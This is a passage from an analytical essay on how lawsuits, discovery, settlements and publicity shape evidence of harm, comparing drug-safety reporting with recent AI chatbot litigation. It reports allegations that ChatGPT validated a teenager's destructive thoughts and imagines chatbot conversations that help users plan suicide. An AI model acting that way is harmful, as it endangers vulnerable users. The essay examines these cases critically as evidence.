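| | Rofecoxib (Vioxx) | Bendectin |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of users with non-users | More heart attacks and strokes among users | No measurable increase in birth defects |
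| Manufacturer's record at trial | Won most cases | Won about two thirds |
| Reason it left the market | A clinical trial | The cost of lawsuits |
| Outcome for the manufacturer | $4.85 billion settlement | Loss of the product |

The two manufacturers had similar records at trial, and both drugs left the market, so an outsider could not have used either fact to identify the dangerous drug. The plaintiffs' stories would not have helped either, because both groups had suffered real injuries after taking a drug. Telling the drugs apart required comparing people who had taken each one with people who had not. Discovery can expose such a comparison only if a company has already made one and kept it private.

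### How reporters use court files

Documents that lawyers obtain have little effect on the public until somebody reads and explains them. In *Law as Source*, Shapira (2018) argues that courts and journalists depend on each other to inform the public. His main example is the Boston Globe's investigation of child abuse by Catholic priests. The reporters noticed the pattern by counting the lawsuits against individual priests, and found evidence of the cover-up in internal Church documents attached to court motions. Without their work, he thinks, the courts would probably have kept settling and sealing one case after another.

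Shapira also interviewed 40 experienced reporters and analysed the winners of the Pulitzer Prize for investigative reporting from 1995 to 2015. Legal documents were crucial in over half of the winning projects. These are some of the most successful investigations in American journalism, so legal documents may be crucial in a much smaller share of everyday reporting.

According to an article on ProMarket, part of the appeal is that the phrase "according to court documents" makes a story more credible, and that an accurate report of such documents is almost immune to a libel suit. But a complaint is also a court document, so the phrase can introduce either an executive's actual email or an untested allegation, and the newspaper has the same legal protection in both cases.

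Reporters also supply cases to lawyers. Sam Nelson's mother first told his story to SFGate, a news site, because she wanted to warn people about asking chatbots for medical advice. Soon afterwards, according to The Star, the lawyer Meetali Jain messaged her. The resulting lawsuit led to more coverage, including the New York Times report. The news reports and the court file all rely on the same chatbot conversations and the same mother's account, but a reader could mistake them for independent confirmation.

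### What came out about Meta and the chatbot companies

The social media cases produced the kind of internal evidence that was missing from the Bendectin lawsuits. A filing against Meta that became public in November 2025 described a 2020 experiment called Project Mercury. Meta's researchers, working with the survey firm Nielsen, found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta then ended the research and kept the results to itself. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. The participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better, which weakens the result, but such an experiment is still much better evidence about cause than a collection of personal accounts of harm.

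New Mexico's case against Meta revealed an internal estimate that about 100,000 children a day were sexually harassed on Facebook and Instagram. Individual complaints could not have provided that figure, however many there were. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had committed thousands of violations, and the penalty was $375 million. According to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026), the judge later ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month. Meta disagrees with the verdict.

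The lawsuits over chatbot injuries have so far revealed much less from inside the companies. Most of the evidence the public has seen is conversations that families found themselves, and in the Raine case the two sides quote different parts of them. The order coordinating the California cases also delayed new discovery motions. When eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, they used evidence they could get without discovery. Their complaints drew on whistleblowers, guardrails that anyone could test and the company's public admissions, as Bernard and Hendrix describe.

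Chatbot companies have changed their products since the lawsuits began. Character.AI introduced a separate model for users under 18 and began notifying teenagers who had spent more than an hour on the service, according to the ABA Journal. It later barred children from its chatbots. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model at issue in most of the cases, in February 2026. Jain told Nelson's parents that publicity had not made OpenAI change course but a lawsuit could.

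She may be right, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. The companies were also facing bad press, and in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. AI companies also regularly retire old models. And a product change is weak evidence that the product was doing harm, because lawsuits can make even a safe product too expensive to sell, as they did with Bendectin. Restricting children's access may well have been a good idea, but the lawsuits haven't shown whether it prevented any deaths.

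### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

Most documents that become famous through discovery were picked by lawyers because they were damaging. A good lawyer with access to a million emails will probably find a few terrible ones, whatever the company's usual conduct. But discovery can also produce a random sample, which shows how common something is, as in the copyright case between the New York Times and OpenAI.

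The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging among other things that ChatGPT reproduced its articles, and attached 100 examples of GPT-4 copying its text. OpenAI called exact copying a "rare bug" (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI accuses New York Times of 'not telling the full story'*) and said the newspaper had manipulated its prompts to force the model to copy (OpenAI, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*). As with chatbots and suicide, the public had examples chosen by one side and an assurance from the other. Neither side gave the rate at which ordinary users received copied articles.

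OpenAI had the data to find out. It keeps tens of billions of conversations, according to *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026). But those might not be typical, because users can delete theirs. At a hearing in January 2025, the court raised the possibility that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would delete the evidence. A proposed order on sampling repeated this concern (*Daily News LP v. Microsoft Corporation*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). If those users did delete their conversations, the surviving ones would underrepresent copying. That May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep, from then on, conversations that it would otherwise delete (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025).

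The news publishers asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million. The sample would cover consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. Each entry would contain a whole conversation instead of a single reply.

OpenAI then objected to handing over all 20 million conversations. It argued in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that over 99.99% of them were irrelevant to the claims, and it offered to search the sample and produce only the conversations involving the publishers' work. In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), it warned that anyone suing an AI company could now demand tens of millions of conversations. Wang rejected the offer, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.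 He found that she had properly weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the data.

Measuring a rate requires the irrelevant conversations as well as the relevant ones. If OpenAI had done the search, it would have decided what counted as a match, and the publishers could not have checked what it missed. With the full sample, each side can apply its own definition and divide its count by the same total.

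In October 2026 OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is 1.2 per million. If the sample is random, sampling error alone puts the true rate between roughly 0.8 and 1.8 per million. OpenAI says the publishers' experts also found tiny rates.

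This supports OpenAI's claim that exact copying is rare, and it shows that 100 selected examples can be a misleading guide to ordinary use. But at the same rate, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 verbatim copies. The rate also depends on how OpenAI's expert defined copying, and a search for exact matches would miss close paraphrases. Deleted conversations could also have made the rate too low.

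The publishers say that the data are unreliable. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 they asked the court to penalise OpenAI for hiding evidence. They allege that an OpenAI engineer's deposition contradicted two years of the company's statements about its ability to search its data. According to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (2026), they also allege that OpenAI already had about 78 million anonymised conversations, which it had used to study copying before the Times sued. They say that OpenAI replaced millions of conversations in the sample of 20 million and blacked out so much text that the sample was unusable. If the replacements were not random, the margin of error above means very little.

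OpenAI says it discovered that the publishers' lawyers had paid for a key study without disclosing it, and that the publishers withdrew the study in 2026 after the court granted OpenAI's motion. One advantage of evidence in court over evidence in a newspaper is that each side has a strong reason to look for faults in the other's.

A similar sample could show how often ChatGPT gives dangerous replies to people who mention suicide, but not how many of those people came to harm, because researchers can't follow up with anonymous users.

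### Sealed files and settlements

Much of what discovery uncovers never becomes public. Courts often issue a protective order, which lets the two sides exchange confidential material on condition that they don't publish it. These orders protect legitimate interests, including the privacy of twenty million people's conversations and companies' trade secrets, but they also prevent independent researchers from checking OpenAI's count of 24. The public version of OpenAI's brief is redacted, and the full version is under seal. The publishers' 76-page reply to the other side's motions is also public only in redacted form, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

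A trial would make more of the evidence public and let lawyers cross-examine the experts in open court. The OpenAI copyright case may not go to trial, however. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that both sides have asked Judge Stein to decide the main questions without one.

Settlements can also keep evidence secret. In 2005 Eli Lilly agreed to pay $690 million to settle more than 8,000 lawsuits over the antipsychotic olanzapine, on terms that barred publication of the discovery documents. Kesselheim and Avorn say these included data on how often patients had suffered the side effects. Some company documents came out only through other lawsuits over the same drug. They showed that Lilly had played down research linking it to weight gain and high blood sugar, and had told its sales staff, "Don't introduce the issue!!!" If every plaintiff had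 settled on the same terms, the public might never have seen them. Because we usually learn about such cases only when the information eventually gets out, as Shapira points out in *The Case for Openness* (2020), a chapter of his later book, nobody can count the ones that remain secret.

Meta's settlement in August 2026 ended a trial in its second week, before Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, was expected to testify. It also stopped the trials that 25 other states had planned. Besides the money, the states got daily time limits, a night mode and parental controls for teenagers, according to Sorace (2026) in *Meta settles federal trial over claims Facebook, Instagram addict children*. That may be better for children than a verdict several years later, but the public lost four weeks of evidence.

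Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026, before any jury had heard the evidence about Sewell Setzer's death. Calvert reports that the plaintiffs' law firm joined Character.AI in a statement praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety. He notes that the settlements leave open whether a chatbot is a product, whether the First Amendment protects its replies, and how a court should decide what caused a suicide.

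Settling was presumably the right choice for some of the families, who had no duty to spend years in court to help researchers. But settlements create another selection problem, because if companies tend to settle the cases they expect to lose, the most revealing documents are the least likely to become public.

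## Whether more reports mean more harm

The coordinated group of ChatGPT lawsuits in California grew from eight cases in November 2025 to 33 by December 2026. People who think the record exaggerates AI harm attribute such growth to publicity and lawyers' advertising. Those who think it misses most of the harm say victims are only now realizing what happened to them. The count would also rise if chatbots had become more dangerous or just gained more users.

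Drug regulators have faced the same problem for decades, and they have better data. Most side effects are never reported to them, but a spontaneous report usually names the drug and the suspected reaction, and shows when it was received and whether a doctor, a patient or a lawyer sent it. The FDA keeps these reports in its Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which researchers can use to see how reporting changes after an official warning or a wave of lawsuits.

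### The reporting odds ratio

FAERS doesn't show how many people took a drug without trouble, so analysts compare reports with other reports. They ask whether a reaction makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of the reports on all other drugs. To find out, they sort the whole database into four groups, which *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* labels a, b, c and d. Here they are with invented numbers:

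| | Reports of bowel disease | Reports of other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 10 | b = 990 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 |

reporting odds ratio = (a/b) / (c/d)

Bowel disease accounts for one in 100 reports in both rows, so the ratio is 1 and drug X looks ordinary. A ratio clearly above 1 is a signal, meaning a reason to investigate.

Suppose a law firm sends the FDA 90 more reports about clients who took drug X and have bowel disease. That raises a to 100 and the ratio to 10, though nobody else has fallen ill. All 90 reports may be truthful. The clients were already ill, and people with the same disease who took other drugs had no lawyer to report it for them.

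Extra reports can also hide a danger, an effect drug-safety researchers call masking. If a second drug, Y, has 30 reports of bowel disease and 970 of other reactions, its ratio against the same background is about 3, which would attract attention. Suppose lawyers then send in 2,000 reports of bowel disease with drug X. Those reports count under "all other drugs" when an analyst looks at drug Y, so c rises from 1,000 to 3,000. Drug Y's ratio falls to 1.02, too low to stand out, although the drug is as dangerous as before.

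*Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database. The antidepressant venlafaxine has a signal for rhabdomyolysis, a severe breakdown of muscle. Statins are a known cause of rhabdomyolysis and account for 43% of all reports of it. With the statin reports included, the venlafaxine signal appeared only in 2010. Without them, it would have been visible in 2003, when there were 14 reports, compared with six expected from the rest of the database.

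Publicity can create a signal where there were almost no reports before. Up to 1998, VigiBase had one report of autism with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In 1999, after a fraudulent paper had claimed a link, there were 42, about a hundred times as many as expected. Reports of autism with other vaccines increased too, although none of these vaccines causes autism.

### When lawyers send the reports

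Some patients developed inflammatory bowel disease after taking isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug. Reviewers rated 85 such reports to the FDA and did not find the link "doubtful" in any of them. The reviewers had no comparison group, so they couldn't tell how many of the patients would have become ill anyway. The gastroenterologists Feagan and Khanna (2013) say in *Isotretinoin, Acne, and Crohn's Disease* that this review nevertheless became the basis for a "tsunami of litigation".

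The lawsuits then changed the data. Stobaugh, Deepak and Ehrenpreis (2013), in *Alleged isotretinoin-associated inflammatory bowel disease*, found 2,214 reports of the disease with isotretinoin in FAERS between 2003 and 2011. Lawyers sent 1,944 of them (87.8%) and doctors sent 132, whereas lawyers sent 3.6% of reports across all drugs. The researchers calculated that the lawyers had inflated the signal by a factor of 5.82. They did not check whether the individual reports were accurate, so their result leaves open whether the drug was harmful. *Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin*, a 2026 study, concludes that the best clinical evidence doesn't support isotretinoin as an independent cause of the disease.

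Reports like these can end up as evidence in the lawsuits that produced them. In the isotretinoin litigation, a statistician calculated reporting ratios for Crohn's disease, an inflammatory bowel disease, and said they showed a strong association with the drug. The New Jersey Supreme Court found his opinions unreliable, according to Schachtman Law's *Disproportionality Analyses Misused by Lawsuit Industry*, a blog post by a lawyer on the defence side. But the post also describes a federal judge who let an expert use similar ratios to testify that one type of blood-clot filter was riskier than another. FDA guidance says that reporting rates "can by no means be considered incidence rates".

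Researchers have disagreed about how much lawyers distort the whole database. Rogers, Sarpatwari and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Lawyer-Submitted Reports on Signals of Disproportional Reporting*, tested whether lawyers' reports about one side effect hide another side effect of the same drug. They calculated a measure closely related to the reporting odds ratio with and without the lawyers' reports. For isotretinoin and birth defects, a well-established danger, the largest reduction was from 2.2 to 1.9. For the statin atorvastatin and rhabdomyolysis, it was from 18.0 to 15.4. Both signals remained in every year, and the researchers concluded that lawyers had caused no meaningful distortion.

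*FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals* (Brennan, 2019) describes a reply by two FDA officials, Monica Muñoz and Gerald Dal Pan, who analyzed the whole database. They calculated signals with and without the reports connected to litigation and found 209,198. About 90% appeared both ways, while about 4%, or some 8,000, appeared only without the litigation reports. The most common of these hidden signals were for kidney disease and kidney failure. The officials were most worried about drugs like metoclopramide, which speeds up stomach emptying. Litigation accounted for 65% of its 27,918 reports.

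These results are more compatible than the exchange suggests. Rogers and colleagues chose dangers that doctors already knew about, with ratios that could fall a few points and still count as signals. The ratio for a new or rare side effect is much closer to the threshold. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, a 2026 study of a different group of drugs, notes that serious masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. So lawyers probably distort a few parts of FAERS badly and have little effect on the rest.

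The 90% also makes the database look more stable than it is, because a signal counts as present whether the ratio is 3 or 300. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* (2026) covers reports of osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue, in people taking the antiviral drug tenofovir. Lawyers had filed 84.5% of the 7,027 cases. The reporting odds ratio was 157.9 in all reports and 6.33 in those from health professionals. Both count as signals, but the first is 25 times the size of the second.

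Such signals can still be useful. With the cancer drug docetaxel, lawyers exaggerated the size of a risk that other evidence supports. The drug's signal for hair loss also shrinks sharply without reports from patients and lawyers, many of whom were involved in lawsuits over permanent baldness. However, *Impact of Reporter Type on Signal Detection of Cancer Therapy-Induced Alopecia* (2026) points out that clinical studies have separately found persistent hair loss after docetaxel, and more of it than after a similar drug.

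Nobody has clearly shown how far advertising for clients drives these reports. Elizabeth Tippett and Brian Chen analysed 412,901 reports on 28 groups of drugs that lawyers were advertising about in 2015 and 2016. Reports rose with FDA safety actions and Google searches, but not with the adverts. Schachtman Law's *Lawsuit Industry Advertising Indirectly Stimulates Adverse Event Reporting* objects that Tippett and Chen looked for an effect no more than two months after the adverts. Before a report is filed, someone who answers an advert has to talk to the firm, sign an agreement and release medical records. For testosterone treatments, lawyers sent 68% of the reports, and the surge came about six months after the adverts. This is only one example, and it comes from a lawyer who dislikes such advertising, but a study that stopped at two months would have missed that surge.

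The order of events can also support the plaintiffs' case. Reports of bladder cancer among people taking the diabetes drug pioglitazone rose sharply after an FDA warning, and only two of the following year's reports were connected with litigation, so lawyers can't have caused the first surge. More than 10,000 lawsuits followed, which the manufacturer settled for $2.4 billion. Law firms may have found so many clients because many people had been injured.

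### Warnings and television

Official warnings sometimes sharply increase reporting. Before a safety alert about pergolide, a drug for Parkinson's disease, French doctors had never reported heart-valve damage with it. Afterwards the national database received 63 reports, including five about patients who had become ill before the alert. Their doctors had presumably seen the damage without suspecting the drug. Later research confirmed that pergolide can damage heart valves, so these reports revealed a real harm that had been overlooked.

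But many warnings change reporting very little. *EXISTENCE OF NOTORIETY BIAS IN FDA ADVERSE EVENT REPORTING SYSTEM (FAERS) DATABASE* found that reports increased after the FDA's alert for 11 of 31 drugs and fell or stayed the same for the other 20. In another comparison, reports of the side effect at least doubled relative to other reports after four of 16 FDA warnings. So an earlier warning is not enough evidence to dismiss an increase as stimulated reporting.

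Television may affect the number of reports more than regulators do. About 70,000 New Zealanders take thyroxine, a hormone replacement, and for decades they all took the same brand, Eltroxin. In 2007 the manufacturer moved production to another country and changed the inactive ingredients, so the tablets looked different. The thyroxine was the same, and independent tests found that the body absorbed it equally well. New Zealand had received 14 reports of side effects from Eltroxin over the previous 30 years. In the next 18 months it received more than 1,400, a nearly 2,000-fold increase in the rate.

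People reported more problems where the press covered the story more. Three regions with heavy coverage in local papers had 22% of the population but sent in 41% of the reports. Auckland, where the press paid less attention, had 31% of the population and sent in 16% of the reports. The three regions therefore had about 3.6 times as many reports per person as Auckland.

Faasse, Gamble and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, compared the month before each of three television stories with the month after it:

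| | Median reports a day before | Median reports a day after |
|---|---|---|
| First story | 0 | 13.5 |
| Second story | 6 | 18.5 |
| Third story | 12 | 15.5 |

The third increase was small enough to be due to chance. After the second story, the only symptoms that people reported significantly more often were those the programme had mentioned. This is the most revealing result, because a fault in the tablets would not explain why the increase was limited to symptoms just mentioned on television. Some viewers probably blamed the tablets for headaches or tiredness that they would have had anyway, and others may have felt symptoms because they expected them.

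The coverage may still have revealed some real problems. Average absorption can stay the same even if a few patients get slightly too much or too little of the hormone. Victoria University of Wellington's *The problem with new drugs on the market* (2018) argues that New Zealand was the most likely place in the world for people to notice a fault, because the government at first subsidised only this brand and patients couldn't easily switch. That could explain why New Zealand had more reports than other countries, but not why Auckland differed from the rest of the country, since people in Auckland had no other brand either.

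Something similar happened in New Zealand in 2018, when patients changed to a different brand of venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* found that reports of side effects averaged six a month before any coverage, 79 a month while television was running stories, and about 26 a month after print stories.

### Varenicline and suicide

The closest parallel to the chatbot cases is varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, which Pfizer sells in the United States as Chantix. It went on sale in 2006, and stories soon appeared in the press and online about users who had become suicidal. Patients and doctors sent similar reports to the FDA. The agency began a review in November 2007, and in July 2009 it ordered Pfizer to add a boxed warning, the strongest kind, about suicidal thoughts, hostility and depression.

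By September 2010 the FDA had received 9,575 serious American reports about varenicline (Chantix), compared with 1,751 about bupropion when used to quit smoking (Moore, Furberg and colleagues, *Suicidal Behavior and Depression in Smoking Cessation Treatments*, 2011). Lawsuits over varenicline had begun in 2008. Pfizer eventually faced more than 2,700, and in 2012 it agreed to settle about 80% of them for some $273 million (Tobacco Reporter, *Pfizer agreed to settle most Chantix quit-drug lawsuits for about $273 million*, 2013).

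By 2012, comparisons between users and non-users already suggested that varenicline did not increase psychiatric harm, even though the news included thousands of reports, thousands of plaintiffs, a government warning and a large settlement. *The Food and Drug Administration and varenicline* (Davies and Thomas, 2016) describes two American studies, with results in 2011, that matched smokers on varenicline with similar smokers on nicotine replacement. The varenicline users were no more likely to go to hospital for psychiatric problems, though the second study was too imprecise to rule out a doubling of the risk. Davies, Thomas and others then followed 119,546 British patients and found no evidence of more self-harm or suicide with varenicline, but the FDA kept its warning.

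It had also ordered a randomised trial, known as EAGLES. Anthenelli, Benowitz and colleagues (2016) published the results in *Neuropsychiatric safety and efficacy of varenicline, bupropion, and nicotine patch in smokers*. They gave 8,144 smokers in 16 countries varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither the smokers nor the researchers knew who was taking what. The table shows how many smokers had a moderate or severe psychiatric side effect, such as depression, aggression or suicidal thoughts.

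| | Varenicline | Bupropion | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers with no psychiatric disorder | 1.3% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Smokers with a psychiatric disorder | 6.5% | 6.7% | 5.2% | 4.9% |

Among smokers with no psychiatric disorder, varenicline users had fewer problems than people taking a placebo. Among smokers with a psychiatric disorder, the rate of problems was 1.6 percentage points higher with varenicline, but the difference could have been due to chance (95% confidence interval: 0.4 points lower to 3.6 points higher).

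As with Bendectin, many users would have had the same problem anyway. At the placebo rate, about 24,000 in every million smokers with no psychiatric disorder would develop psychiatric problems within months, and many would blame the drug they were taking if it was in the news. Smokers are also more likely than other people to have mental health problems already, as Davies and Thomas point out. The timing of the reports was unreliable too. In a single quarter the FDA received 26,000 varenicline reports about earlier events that nobody had filed properly, so a chart by date of receipt would have shown a spike in harm that didn't happen.

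The trial doesn't clear varenicline completely. Pfizer and the maker of bupropion paid for it, although the FDA helped to design it. The researchers excluded people at high risk of suicide. Only 2,016 participants took varenicline, so if the drug drove one user in 10,000 to suicide, the trial would probably have missed it. The Hospitalist reported that ten of the FDA's advisers voted to remove the boxed warning, four to change it and five to keep it. The agency removed it in December 2016, after "nearly a decade of scrutiny" (Perrone, 2016, *US drops bold warning from anti-smoking pills Chantix, Zyban*). The FDA (2016) described the risk as "lower than previously suspected" but still present, especially for people with a mental illness.

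False alarms can also lead to deaths. In EAGLES, the odds of quitting were 3.6 times as high with varenicline as with a placebo. Davies and Thomas show that its sales fell steadily from 2007 to 2014. They can't prove that the warning was responsible, but if it was, some smokers who might have quit have presumably died.

### The waves of AI lawsuits

Chatbot litigation seems to be growing much as the varenicline and isotretinoin cases did. Seven more suits followed about ten weeks after the Raine family's, and law firms were soon advertising for clients. In the testosterone data, lawyers' reports to the FDA surged about six months after the adverts. If lawsuits take a similar time to prepare, some of the suits filed in 2026 may reflect law firms' advertising in 2025. The plaintiffs' lawyers could test this by publishing how many people contacted them each month and when each person was harmed,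 but they have little reason to do so.

Counts of AI lawsuits in general have the same weakness. Trout and colleagues took 173 American and foreign suits over generative AI, filed between 2023 and 2025, from a database at George Washington University, and found that the annual number roughly tripled. They warn that filing rates reflect "the legal market's response to AI as much as underlying harm". Their keyword search also picked up copyright disputes, which are not evidence of injuries to users. Business spending on AI models grew much faster than the number of suits, so lawsuits per dollar spent fell by 88%. Someone could therefore cite the rise in lawsuits to argue that AI is becoming more dangerous, or the fall in lawsuits per dollar to argue the opposite.

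An index combining lawsuits, incident reports and companies' own disclosures grew much more slowly than AI use in 44 of 45 versions. The exception left out both lawsuits and the AI Incident Database, the two sources most open to publicity effects, and showed incidents growing faster than use. Missing data from 2023 probably explain much of this difference, so it would be wrong to conclude that AI is getting less safe. But the reassuring trend does depend on sources that reporters and lawyers helped to create.

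Attention affects news databases even more strongly. The clearest example so far is the OECD monitor, where self-harm entries rose tenfold between 2024 and 2025 because of one individual case in the first year and three in the second. Such a database would be hard to correct in the way that researchers corrected the tenofovir figures, by setting aside every report that did not come from a health professional. In a news database, an article about a lawyer's allegation counts as much as one about a coroner's finding unless somebody reads both and records the difference.

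Reports about some products can also mask a problem with another. Suppose an analyst used an incident database to check whether suicides made up an unusually high share of a new companion chatbot's incidents. The comparison group would include the ChatGPT and Character.AI cases, which would make a high share of suicides look normal. The new chatbot might then not stand out, even if it were just as dangerous as the others.

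Doctors may soon report more cases. Calvert expects official interest in chatbots to encourage research into AI psychosis, and notes that recognition as a psychiatric disorder would help plaintiffs. Recognition would also give doctors a name for cases they now record as ordinary psychosis, perhaps without mentioning the chatbot. The number of recorded cases would then increase even if no more people became ill, much as reports of valve damage did in France, though the cases themselves could still be genuine.

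### What a chat log adds

An important difference from drug reports is that a saved chatbot conversation records the exposure itself, with the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, usually in order and with dates. A drug report contains somebody's statement that a patient took a pill and later became ill, but nothing that shows what the pill did.

This changes what we can learn from a surge of reports. In the invented example, the 90 reports from lawyers added nothing to the evidence against drug X, because people get bowel disease whether or not they take it. Suppose instead that a law firm's adverts bring in 90 complete conversations in which a chatbot helps someone plan a suicide. Each is a failure that anyone can read, even if the family came forward because of an advert, since the advert could not have changed the chatbot's replies. The adverts would still make it impossible to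 calculate how often the chatbot fails.

The conversations have to be complete, however. In the Raine case, according to Calvert, OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources or people he trusted more than 100 times. His parents say that it validated his most destructive thoughts. Both could be true of the same months of conversation, and a complaint or a press release will quote only the parts that help one side. Even a complete log shows only what the user read, and can't establish whether he would have died without reading it.

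Deaths also differ from the symptoms in the thyroxine scare. A television programme can make a viewer notice a headache or blame it on a tablet, but it can't make a family imagine that someone has died. Publicity about deaths mostly changes what relatives look for and whom they blame. A surge in reported deaths is therefore stronger evidence of actual deaths than a surge in reported headaches is of actual illness, but it's no better evidence that the product was responsible.

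Drugs stay much the same from year to year. The active ingredient in Eltroxin had not changed, so a 2,000-fold increase in reports looked suspicious. But OpenAI changes ChatGPT often, and a new version could really be more dangerous than the last. The lawyers in the first eight coordinated cases say this happened with GPT-4o, and date the harms from April 2025 onwards.

The dates of the injuries could help separate the two explanations. If publicity alone were producing the cases, some parents who read about Adam Raine should also have sued over deaths from 2023 and 2024. If GPT-4o was worse than earlier versions, the injuries should cluster in the months when people were using it, even after allowing for the growing number of users. The first eight cases do cluster this way, but that is weak evidence. Their lawyers wanted one judge to manage them together, so they had good reason to pick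 cases about the same version. Older conversations are also more likely to have been lost, and older claims may be too late to file. A better test would sort every inquiry the law firms received, including those they turned down, by the date of the injury.

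## How common the harms are when there is a denominator

Calculating a rate requires dividing the number of cases by the exposure. Some lawsuits already include a rate, but it can be as misleading as a raw count.

In November 2023 the estates of two elderly patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over its use of nH Predict. This program compares a patient with six million others to forecast how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth used these forecasts to overrule doctors and stop paying for nursing home care, and that the company knew the program had a "90% error rate". UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it does not use nH Predict to decide coverage.

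### Denials that nobody appealed

The 90% comes from a later passage in the complaint, where the lawyers allege that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal, either by the insurer or by a federal administrative judge. They allege this "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they think are true but can't yet prove. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

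At those rates, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180 of those appeals, and nobody would review the other 99,800 denials. The lawyers' figures are therefore consistent with any error rate from 0.18%, if all the unreviewed denials were correct, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong.

The 0.2% is doubtful too. The complaint's footnote cites research on plans sold through the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces, but the patients in this case had Medicare Advantage, a private alternative to the government's insurance for older Americans. According to the health policy organisation KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers offering these plans denied 4.1 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at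 least in part.

| | Lawyers' percentages | Medicare Advantage, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 100,000 | 4.1 million |
| Appealed | 200 | about 470,000 |
| Overturned | 180 | about 380,000 |
| Lowest possible error rate | 0.18% | 9.3% |
| Highest possible error rate | 99.98% | 97.8% |

Although the share of denials appealed is 57 times higher in the second column, the range is still almost useless. These figures also cover all insurers and many kinds of care, so they don't measure nH Predict. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats the 90% and 0.2% figures and adds that over 80% of denied requests for advance approval are reversed on appeal.

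People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the reversal rate probably overstates the error rate among all denials. But the plaintiffs argue that frail patients often give up on good cases, which would make the overstatement smaller. The outcome of an appeal is also an imperfect test of whether a denial was wrong. KFF points out that an insurer may reverse a denial because the first request lacked the right documents. An insurer may also uphold a denial that is still in dispute. One of the two original patients, 91-year-old Gene Lokken, appealed when UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care after he broke his leg and ankle, and the company rejected his appeal. A calculation based on reversals would count that denial as correct, though his estate is suing because it thinks the denial was wrong.

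Doctors could estimate the error rate by reviewing a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone had appealed, as the Harvard malpractice researchers did with hospital records. A sample of 400 would give the rate to within about five percentage points. In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether it had designed the technology to override doctors, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The two sides were still arguing over the pleadings in August, as the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) shows.

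### What the chatbot companies counted

For chatbots, the companies have the best denominators because they hold the conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published two months after the Raine family sued, gives three estimates:

| Possible sign of trouble | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
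| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide uses a broader definition, which includes suicidal thoughts and indirect hints. With 700 million weekly users, 0.15% is about a million people and 0.07% is about 490,000.

These are estimates of how many users seem to be in trouble, and most of those users might have been in the same trouble without ChatGPT. The estimates don't measure the harm ChatGPT does, just as the number of suicidal people who call a crisis line doesn't measure the harm the line does.

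Detection is also uncertain. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the dangerous conversations. When real cases are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real cases. Suppose 500 of every million users are in crisis, and the software catches 400 of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It then flags about 1,400 people, or 0.14%, which is nearly three times the true rate, and most of those people are not in crisis. A stricter filter would make the estimate too low instead. OpenAI warns that its estimates may "change materially" as its methods improve.

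Turning a weekly share into a yearly one also requires knowing how long people's crises last. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same people showed suicidal signs every week, and 7.8% if different people did each week.

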